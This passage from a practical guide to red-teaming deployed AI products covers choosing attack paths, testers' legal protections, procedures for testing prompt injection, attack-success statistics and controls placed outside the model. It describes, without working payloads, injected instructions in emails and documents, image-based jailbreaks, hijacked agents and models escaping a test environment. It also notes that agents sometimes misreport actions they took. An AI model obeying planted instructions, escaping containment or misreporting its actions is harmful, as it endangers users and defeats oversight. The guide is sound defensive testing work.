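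By contrast, misinformation, where a model gives a wrong or misleading answer that people or programs believe, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh. A team that worked down the list from the top could therefore run out of time before reaching what might be the most likely harm from the car dealer's chatbot, a wrong answer about a price or a warranty.

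The catalogues are also poorly suited to finding gaming, such as the padded videos. Reviewers are more likely to find these attack paths by comparing what the system is optimised for with its intended goal.

### Simple techniques often work

Researchers have developed attacks that use a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output, to search systematically for an input that produces the result an attacker wants. These attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide, and a lot of computing power.

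By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on top of an image.

They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of real web pages that had got past a phishing detector, a program that looks for fake sites built to steal passwords. Among 100 pages that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector, the attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching logos. Attackers have little reason to try something harder while simple tricks work.

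Bullwinkel and colleagues support the finding only with cases from their own company, and they don't report how often simple and sophisticated techniques succeeded against the same product. Their operations also predate the current generation of models and agents. Still, the finding is encouraging for a short review, because a small team without specialist equipment can try many of the things a real attacker would try first.

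### The criticism of testing only the model

Several researchers argue that AI red teams spend too much effort on models and too little on the systems around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning the exercise, scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

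A survey of papers cannot show what companies do in private, and published research may favour novel attacks on models. Microsoft's team, for example, describes an operation that combined prompt injections with the system's ability to run code to extract private data. The gap may be smaller in practice, but it still matters because real attackers will use whichever part of a product lets them in.

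Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow from cybersecurity. They recommend written rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do, and exercises that imitate a realistic adversary. They also want established procedures for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, and better shared tools. For AI weaknesses with no known fix, they advise reporting whole classes of weakness and designing systems that stay safe when the model fails.

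Others think that AI and ordinary software are different enough to need separate methods and institutions, and that making AI follow cybersecurity's practices would hold the field back while it is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route however defenders are organised. They add that individually safe parts can be unsafe in combination, and that a system can be secure despite insecure parts if the right controls surround them. This seems the stronger argument for a team reviewing one deployed product, because the customer is exposed to the whole product, whatever institutions would suit the field best.

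Red teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in models they have already built. They propose testing both the model and the wider system, with the system-level work running from a product's conception to its retirement.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend studying how components interact, pairing red teaming with ordinary testing, setting up shared channels for reporting flaws, passing findings between the two levels in both directions, looking for threats that arise only from interactions, and monitoring how behaviour changes over time. A team with a few days can't do most of this, but it can pass findings between levels. For example, if the inventory shows that an assistant can send mail, the testers know which model failures to look for. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity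 methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

### Starting from losses

STPA-Sec offers a more formal way to work backwards. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for preventing accidents, to security. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) sets out its steps. Analysts name the *losses* they must prevent, then the *hazards*, or conditions that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and use it to identify *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands (or missing commands) that would create a hazard. Finally, they look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action.

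For the agent that reads invoices and prepares payments, the loss is the company's money, and the hazard is a payment on its way to the wrong account. The unsafe control action is preparing that payment without confirming the account details. A forged invoice, hidden text in a real one, or a supplier's typing error could cause it. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both.

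They tried the method in a wargame about drones guarding the edge of a military base, where an AI agent helped one person supervise them all. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team used a modified version to plan attacks with incomplete knowledge of the system. The red team worked out what any such system would have to do, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. Every responsibility it identified appeared in the blue team's design.

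One unsafe action was a drone's failure to raise an alert about an unidentified person. The red team proposed disguising intruders as friendly troops, but this failed because the blue team had given its own troops machine-readable tags. The red team also proposed using patterned patches to confuse the drone's vision, which was left for practical testing. Its third plan, to draw the drone off its route by creating ambiguous signals elsewhere, succeeded because the blue team had no defence against it.

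The red team produced 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and directs attackers towards serious losses and the connections between components. The figures give mixed support to the claim about defenders, who missed just over half of the attacks. There was only one exercise, and no comparison team used another method, so it is impossible to tell whether an ordinary brainstorm would have done better or worse.

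### Failures between suppliers' components

A control diagram is hard to draw when different companies own parts of the system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe an imagined workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The employer's database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The system passes a crisis plan to another company's model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing complaint about stress becomes a formal report at work.

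Nobody attacked this system, and each component may have worked as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh call the process a *cascade*, in which components change what later components receive and the effects accumulate. Testing the language model alone would miss the cascade, while testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unwanted report but not which component caused it. Each supplier usually sees and controls only its own part.

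They propose a direction for research, not a finished method. A short review can still record in its inventory who controls each component and who can see what it does. In the chatbot's case, the employer might discover that nobody on its staff knows how the outside service decides what counts as a crisis. It could then ask the supplier or test the service with some ordinary complaints.

### Choosing a few paths

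By now the team probably has more paths than it can test. Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating, before an exercise begins, how much each part of the system is worth to the organisation and how likely somebody is to exploit it. A team using Mozilla's half-hour format doesn't need to spend much time on likelihood, but a team that has to drop most of its paths does need to estimate it.

Likelihood is easier to discuss in terms of the attacker's costs and rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. A path deserves priority if it takes little money or effort to follow and leads to something valuable. ATLAS's maturity labels can add evidence that a technique has worked elsewhere, but a low label does not prove that a system is safe.

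Defenders can misjudge what attackers value. In the drone exercise, both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked death and injury first and sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked sensitive information first. A team that ranks attack paths only by how much they would hurt its own organisation may therefore neglect the ones an outsider has most reason to try.

It also makes sense to favour paths that can help the team understand more than one case. In the exercise, the red team prioritised attacks that would work on differently built versions of the system, and the blue team prioritised defences that would help in several scenarios. For the invoice agent, testing whether it confirms changed account details covers both the forged invoice and the honest typing error.

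Suppose the team reviewing the email assistant has time to test two paths. The scammer's link should be one of them, because sending an email takes almost no effort and the result could be serious. The other might be a summary that leaves out an important deadline. This failure involves no attacker, but could happen to any user on any day. The team could leave out an attempt to copy the underlying model through thousands of queries and record it as untested, because it would take more effort and mainly hurt the model's supplier.

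The ranking can only include paths that somebody has thought of. In the drone exercise, the red team found 11 attacks that the defenders had missed, although it lacked full knowledge of the system. That is a good reason to show the inventory to someone who did not help write it, and ask what they would try, before the team chooses its final few paths.

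## Testing the paths and interpreting the results

The team reviewing the email assistant has picked two paths, the scammer's link and the summary that leaves out a deadline. Testing the first means sending hostile emails to a product that reads real people's mail, so the team needs to agree on rules before anyone writes an attack.

### Rules for testing a live system

Testers need written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The permission should name the system, the accounts, the dates, the kinds of attack and anything off limits. The product's owner can't always authorise every test. If the assistant runs on one company's model and sends mail through another's servers, the team also has to check both suppliers' terms, which may forbid what the testers plan to do. Under OpenAI's terms in 2024, users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", 404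 Media reported in *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI*.

Testers should run the attacks on accounts they have created and filled with invented emails, contacts and files. It helps to include a made-up account number that appears nowhere else. If that number turns up where it shouldn't, the assistant has leaked it rather than guessed it.

Test accounts don't fully protect real users, because the two may share a document store or a ranking. A hostile document in a shared store could affect a customer's answer, and a tester's clicks could change what other people see. It is safer to attack a copy of the system that has the production model, instructions, filters and permissions, but fake data and tools that can't reach anyone. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in which an agent had simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel. An isolated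 container stood in for the user's computer, so testing whether an attacker could make the agent run a malicious program didn't put a real machine at risk.

The team should also decide in advance to stop if a test touches a real person's data or reaches a system outside the agreement, or if there are signs that a real attacker has already got into the system, since more testing could destroy the evidence. Somebody who can switch the system off has to be reachable throughout. Containment can fail even at a leading AI company. In July 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

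After a successful test, the team has a working attack and perhaps some leaked data. Only the people who will fix the problem need the full details, and a summary of the type of attack and its effect is enough for everyone else. If the weakness is in a supplier's model, the supplier needs to know too.

### Legal protection for testers

Employees who test their own company's system with written permission usually face little risk under hacking laws. Outsiders have less protection, and so does a team whose test reaches somebody else's system.

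The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that its prosecutors would not use the law to charge security researchers who act in good faith and cause no harm, according to CISO2CISO, a security news site. The policy covers only prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, is another source of risk. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for good-faith AI research. 404 Media reported that the Justice Department supported them, while a lobbyist for app developers argued that researchers should get a company's consent first. The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but took the view that several common testing techniques do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *A Partial Win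 for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, pointed out that AI researchers still lacked a clear safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet its conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next three-yearly round of exemptions in June, so the position could change.

Companies can protect outside testers themselves, though few have done so. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven top developers of generative AI, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, launched a standard promise for organisations to adopt. It authorises good-faith testing of their AI systems and sets out legal protections for the testers (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The promise is voluntary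 and also covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour (Johnson, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026).

The law is even less settled when an AI agent does the testing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing US law may not clearly settle AI companies' liability when their agents hack systems without authorisation. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

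In Britain, researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The government's May 2026 proposal would have covered only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have had to stop as soon as they found a flaw, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Only accredited British nationals would have qualified, and about 300 people had the accreditation. They would also have had to do the tests personally, and the proposal didn't address whether an AI tool's work would count. The government promised a defence again on 9 December, but the plan doesn't specify who would qualify and is not yet law, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). For now, even well-meaning testers in either country are much safer with written permission.

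### Turning a path into a test

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out a nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. Testers first collect known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and check that they cover the main strategies. They remove any attack whose success the organisation would accept, but keep it in case the organisation becomes less tolerant. The car dealer, for example, may not mind a customer getting the chatbot to write a silly poem.

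Next, the team tailors its attacks to the sensitive data the system holds, the outputs that would be unacceptable in this setting, and any actions the system can trigger. For the email assistant, they would try to get a harmless test link into a summary. A generic attack that tries to make the assistant swear wouldn't show whether the scammer's link could appear in one.

The testers then pair each attack with a way of detecting harm, so that a program can run as much of the test as possible. In one of the AI Exchange's examples, the attack asks for somebody's phone number and the detector looks for any series of digits. This check is easy to run, but an order number would also trigger it. For harms with no obvious pattern, the AI Exchange recommends a generative model or a human reader.

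Testers have to run the attacks through the whole system, including its filters, because a test of the bare model could find problems that the product already blocks. Untrusted content should also arrive by its normal route. For example, a hostile email should be sent as an email, since the software that prepares messages for the model might remove hidden text. For assistants that search a collection of documents, the AI Exchange has testers confirm that the search returns the planted document before they check whether the model obeys it. Otherwise they might conclude that the model resisted an attack it never received.

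If a filter detects an attack, a reworded version may still get through, and many tools can produce variations automatically. The AI Exchange uses these variations to measure how much effort an attacker would need, but lowers the estimated risk only slightly when a system resists them. Because the tools are easy to get, this resistance mainly deters casual attackers.

After repeated runs, the testers judge how severe each successful attack is. If a chatbot gives out dangerous information, for example, they consider whether the person could easily have found it elsewhere. The system fails the test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The AI Exchange assumes that attackers already know the published attacks, so it treats likelihood as high wherever they can type to the system directly. For indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether attackers can plant their text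 unnoticed. An attack that succeeds but triggers an alert may be acceptable if people would respond fast enough to limit the damage.

Testers use a separate procedure for predictive systems, searching for inputs that fool the model. They consider only inputs that an attacker could really produce, and they stop once they have put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would. In the AI Exchange's example, a tester at first can't find a harmful input for a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. A realistic attacker could be a machine learning expert with several days available, so the tester trains a lookalike model on a database of horse pictures, finds inputs that fool it, and discovers that one of them would also cause serious harm in the real system. Recommenders also need other measures, such as how far an actor can move an item up the ranking.

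### Attack success rate

If an attack reaches the harmful result in 3 of 50 attempts, its attack success rate is 6 per cent. The team has to define what counts as the harmful result and what counts as an attempt before testing starts. For the scammer's link, success could mean that the test link appears in the summary and is clickable, and an attempt could be summarising one email in a fresh session.

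A low success rate can still be a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A scammer who emails 50 users of the assistant is in roughly this position. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

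If testers make 30 attempts and none succeeds, they can't conclude that the true success rate is zero. If it were 10 per cent, 30 failures in a row would still happen about 4 per cent of the time. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is usually defined as the success rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. For 30 attempts, that limit is 9.5 per cent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of attempts, gives 10 per cent.

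If a path works on 2 per cent of attempts, 30 test attempts would more often than not produce no successes, and an attacker who then made 50 attempts would probably get through.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a path with a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

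Published tests sometimes leave out this uncertainty. *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems* (Gao, Kotta and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial assistant that helps people find satellite images and other geographic data. A language model played eight kinds of attacker, with 100 conversations for each. Two of the attackers tried to extract secrets such as access keys and the system's hidden instructions, and both failed every time. The paper reports their success rate as 0.0 ± 0.0 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the upper limit after 100 failures in 100 conversations is about 3 per cent. Each conversation also lasted at most three turns, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns that a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

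Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, thinks clean results deserve more credit than some critics give them, provided the harm would be fairly common in an unsafe system. About 300 clean attempts put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts, and one in a hundred thousand takes about 300,000. A team can therefore learn a lot from a short review about whether the assistant often leaves out deadlines. If a failure would be disastrous even once in 100,000 emails, the team needs other evidence, such as proof that the assistant has no permission to do the damage.

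### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. This is roughly true when testers repeat one attack in fresh sessions on an unchanged system, but not if the system retains information from earlier sessions or a filter blocks an account after its first few suspicious messages.

Attempts are also less independent when they resemble one another. If the 30 attempts were three attacks, each worded ten ways, the model might respond similarly to all ten versions of an attack. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. With groups of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 30 attempts provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. Kaur treats this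 as an approximation, but the similarity certainly means that the true rate could be higher than the simple calculation allows.

Attempts are harder to count when a human tester adapts. Someone might spend an afternoon trying to talk the car dealer's bot into a bad price, changing tactics after every refusal. Kaur counts this as one attempt, even if it takes a hundred messages. A second attempt would need a different tester, or at least one who uses nothing learned from the first.

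If an afternoon of testing fails to produce the harm, that can still be good evidence that a system is acceptable, provided the same effort would have succeeded against most unsafe systems and few acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure succeeds against unsafe models 90 per cent of the time and against acceptable ones 10 per cent of the time. When it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeded against acceptable models 85 per cent of the time instead, five failures would be weaker evidence than that single failure. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, Kaur wants testers to try the procedure on a reference model that they know can produce the harm. AI companies often have such models, but almost none report the result of this test.

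### What happened when NIST repeated its attacks

NIST's agent-hijacking evaluation directly measured the effect of repeating an attack. NIST staff asked an agent to do an ordinary task, such as dealing with a user's email, and planted malicious instructions in the data it would read. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

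When NIST tested attacks for five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. A team that tested each attack once would have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

The result also shows that putting an average success rate into the formula would exaggerate the danger from some attacks. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80 per cent, so some attacks must have kept failing however often the staff repeated them.

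The average also hid large differences in harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. NIST notes that data theft had a low success rate but would be far more serious than the harmless email. Attacks that ran a malicious program were serious and often succeeded. A short review should therefore report each path separately.

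Fixed test sets also overstate how secure a system is against adversaries who adapt. In the same evaluation, attacks developed specifically for the model being tested raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent.

### Comparing success rates

Managers usually want a comparison, for example between two suppliers' chatbots. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its quantity accurately.

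Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparing attack success rates can mislead when one attack gets more tries than another. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack method and 31 per cent for a rival. But the new method got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the rival got a single response. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98 per cent of the time. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to an older Llama 2 model 50 times each. With a setting that made its answers more varied, the model complied at least once for 83 per cent of the requests.

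The second condition depends partly on the test cases. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. The high "success rates" for that category were therefore weak evidence about safety.

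Even a fair comparison can be inconclusive. After Gao and colleagues tried to strengthen their system's instructions, attempts to pull it off topic succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 77 per cent. With 100 conversations for each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 1.

### Errors by automated judges

When a test produces hundreds of responses, a program usually decides which of them count as harmful. Often this judge is another language model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

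measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × α) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses. On the first system, it catches 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. Something similar has happened in practice. Two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

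False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, and a judge catches 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures. The measured rate will be nearly 6 per cent, and more than four in five of the flagged responses will be harmless. In a short review, people can usually read every flagged response, along with a random sample of the rest to find missed successes. Using a different model as the judge is also sensible. Gao and colleagues used the same model as target, attacker and judge, so the judge may have missed the same problems as the target.

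### Refusals and harmless cases

A judge that reads only the conversation can also miss what an agent did. In its final message, an agent may refuse to send an email that it sent two steps earlier, or an attacker may have instructed it not to mention what it did. Agents also sometimes report payments they never made. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore considers it more effective to look for the effects of an action where they occur than to scan the model's output. For the invoice agent, the testers would check the payment system and the record of tool use. They should also check that the agent can't alter that record.

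Harm can occur before the model replies. If an assistant's search returns a document the user has no right to see, the AI Exchange counts the test as failed even if the model then refuses to use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

A low attack success rate can also come from a system that has stopped being useful. An email assistant that removed every link from its summaries would pass the scammer test, but users would lose the meeting links they need. The AI Exchange recommends including harmless inputs to check that the system still handles them properly, without too many false alarms. For the email assistant, these could be ordinary messages with genuine links, including some from strangers. Running the judge on the same messages shows how often it wrongly reports an attack.

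When the team writes up a path, it should give the number of successes and attempts along with the percentage, and explain what counted as an attempt. Kaur shows why with Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't work out from the published figures how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response because they get one response at a time.

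## Choosing controls and deciding whether to test further

Suppose that in tests, the email assistant put the scammer's link into its summary in 7 of 50 attempts and left a deadline out of 4 of 100 summaries of ordinary emails. The team will usually do better to go back to each path and look for a step that a control can stop than to ask the supplier for a better model or add a line to the assistant's instructions.

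### Matching a control to a point on the path

A scammer sends an email, the assistant reads it, the model copies the link into a summary, the app displays the link and the user clicks it. A control can act at any of these steps or after the click.

| Kind of control | In the email assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | The assistant reads only mail from people the user has written to | A scammer may take over a friend's account |
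| Check an input or output | The app displays a link only if the site is on an approved list | Approved sites can host malicious pages |
| Remove a capability | The app strips every link and adds a button that opens the original email | The summary could still give a false phone number |
| Require approval | The app shows the full address and asks the user to confirm | Users may confirm without reading |
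| Detect | Staff get an alert when one new address appears in many summaries | The first few users have already seen it |
| Recover | Staff block the address, warn users and reset passwords | Nobody can take back stolen data |

Removing the capability is the strongest option here because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad link. Detection and recovery are still worth having, since the team may have missed a route.

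The missed deadline needs a different control, such as ordinary code that finds dates in each email and lists them under the summary. A filter for hostile text would not help, because there is no attacker. When people game the system, as with the padded videos, the right control may be to change what the system rewards.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a rule outside the model

The quickest fix is to tell the model never to repeat links from strangers. This might make the attack succeed less often, but as with the CV, the model reads the instruction and the scammer's text together, so the text can still influence whether the model follows the instruction. Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that developers put markers between the two, but that these markers don't stop prompt injection.

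Software outside a language model can enforce a rule because the model doesn't carry out actions itself. As Rescorla explains, the model writes a structured request for a tool, and the surrounding program, called an agent wrapper, recognises the request, runs the tool and sends back the result. If the wrapper has no function for deleting mail, no email can make the model delete any. Similarly, the app controls what appears on the screen, so it can remove a link the model wrote.

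The OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls which exist only in a system prompt are not enforced against prompt injection. It advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted requests straight to the component that checks permissions. This saves a short review a lot of time because ordinary code normally treats the same request the same way every time. For example, testers can learn more about a filter that removes links by trying forty ways of writing a link than by holding forty conversations with the model. The code may still have bugs, so they need to try unusual formats as well as obvious ones.

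### Assuming that the model will misbehave

Rescorla recommends designing an agent as though its model were "maximally malicious". This advice applies even if the model has no bad intentions, because its designers can't predict how it will behave on new inputs. Good test results therefore can't rule out a later failure. An attacker who can supply input can search for failures, and nobody knows a robust defence against prompt injection. Users also give ambiguous instructions. Designing the agent this way can limit what the model's bad behaviour could do, even when the team can't exclude that behaviour.

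The same limits also help when there is no attacker. Rescorla mentions an AI agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. A wrapper that only let the agent move messages to a recoverable folder would have limited the damage from that error, just as it would from a malicious instruction.

Limiting a model's actions helps less when its answer is what causes the harm. Rescorla gives the example of hidden text in a research paper that tells a model to review the paper favourably, which the model can do without any tools. The recruiter's CV system has the same weakness, and removing its email access wouldn't stop it from recommending the wrong candidate. The recruiter would need a different control, such as having a person read the CVs without seeing the model's score.

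### The cost in usefulness

An assistant that can't show links, open attachments or send mail is safer, but it may not be worth using. Rescorla accepts that each new capability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous, but doesn't measure the trade-off. A review team can measure some of it by running the harmless cases from its tests with and without the control. If 30 of 100 ordinary emails contain a link the user needs, stripping links without the button would make 30 summaries worse, whereas with the button the user would need an extra click.

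When a control relies on human approval and only one request in 1,000 is malicious, the person approving them may stop paying attention. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to check whether false urgency, confusion or this kind of fatigue can get a request past a human who would normally refuse it. Approval probably works best for rare and costly actions, such as paying a supplier whose bank details have just changed.

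Reviewers assume that a model will misbehave in order to find the worst case, not to estimate how often it happens, so this assumption alone doesn't justify applying every possible control. If a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, detection and recovery may be enough.

### When protection around a model is cheaper

Machine learning researchers often respond to attacks by trying to make the model itself robust, meaning that an adversary can't easily control its output. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. Their examples are mostly predictive systems, such as spam filters and face recognition.

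Robustness is expensive. Raff and colleagues put the computing needed to train a robust model at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They compare the two kinds of model with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy given up for robustness. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. If all errors cost the same, and leaving out the cost of training, the models break even when

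z = A × p.

If the standard model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth building, which is only 0.95 percentage points lower.

Raff and colleagues concede that errors don't all cost the same. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster may move the money out of reach, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. This matters a great deal. If a successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even condition becomes

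c × p × (A − z) = (1 − p) × z.

When c is 100 and the other figures are unchanged, the robust model would be worth having even if it lost 47 points of accuracy. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it can lose about 0.9 points. The conclusion depends heavily on how common attacks are, which a company may not know. Raff and colleagues suggest having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to set a statistical upper limit on the share that could be attacks.

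They also recommend several controls outside the model:

- A company can require a credit card or another form of identification before people use the system.
- It can retrain the model every few months, so that an attack built for the old version may stop working.
- It can attach a cryptographic signature to each item of training data and its label, which would reveal any later change to either.

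Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these measures also create work and inconvenience.

Their evidence is an analysis of eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues proposed having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. In another, researchers learned to disguise malicious files from the antivirus product Cylance by studying a copy of the software. A more robust model was one of the few workable defenses in that case, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart. Across the eight cases, Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful when a company had given customers the model, or when an earlier security failure had exposed the model or its data.

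The cases make the argument plausible but don't measure any savings. Raff and colleagues chose the remedies after the event, and their values for the likelihood and cost of each type of attack are their own judgement. They rate attacks on training data as unrealistic for the average company. But Rescorla cites a successful attack on a model's training that used only 250 examples, so a company whose model learns from public text should be less confident of that.

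Raff and colleagues don't expect the advice to hold forever. They predict that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route, as companies fix their ordinary security. They think governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should already consider robust models, along with controls outside the model.

### What the written record contains

The team should leave a record that someone else could use to repeat the work. It starts with the intended goal, the optimisation objective and the gap between them. It then gives the date and the exact configuration tested, including the model version, prompts, tools and permissions. The findings for the email assistant might look like this (the figures are invented).

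| | Scammer's link | Missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Result before the fix | 7 of 50 fresh sessions (14%) | 4 of 100 ordinary emails (4%) |
| Severity | High: could expose passwords | Medium: depends on the deadline |
| Control | App strips links and adds a button | App lists dates found by ordinary code |
| Owner of the fix | Lead app developer | Product manager |
| Result after the fix | 0 of 50; all 40 link formats removed | 1 of 100 |
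| Residual risk | False phone numbers; head of security accepts | Dates in unusual formats; product manager accepts |
| Next retest | 1 March, or after a relevant change | 1 March, or after a relevant change |

Below the table, the team would list the paths it did not test, such as copying the underlying model, and explain why. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, findings should also include the steps to reproduce them. For agents, it bases severity on how much the agent can do alone and whether the effect lasts into later sessions, can spread to other agents, and can be reversed.

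The record should name individuals as well as departments, because a fix assigned only to "engineering" can easily go undone. The person who accepts a residual risk should have the authority to switch the system off instead.

### Retesting a fix

A retest repeats the original attack on the repaired system, then tries variations on it and harmless cases. Testers should first confirm that the control works in normal use. Otherwise, as the AI Exchange points out, they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

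The number of attempts needed to test a fix depends on how often the attack originally worked. If the fix had done nothing and the scammer's link still worked 14 per cent of the time, the chance of 50 failed attempts in a row would be about 1 in 2,000. For an attack that originally worked 2 per cent of the time, the team would need about 150 failed attempts in a row to bring the chance of mistaking an ineffective fix for a working one below 5 per cent. The fall from 4 missed deadlines to 1 could also be due to chance, so the product manager should ask for a larger test before declaring the problem solved.

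Testers also need to try attacks designed for the new version, since tailored attacks did far better than older ones in NIST's agent tests.

### Changes that call for a new review

Test results apply to the configuration the team tested. If the model version, system prompt or filter changes, the team should at least rerun the saved attacks. A new tool, permission or data source can create attack paths the team has never considered, so the team should return to its inventory.

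The objective can change even if the model doesn't. Managers might start basing bonuses on a different metric, or a company might use a chatbot built for staff to answer the public. The team then has to reconsider who would exploit the system and what they would gain. An incident, a near miss or a newly published attack is also a reason to review the system again.

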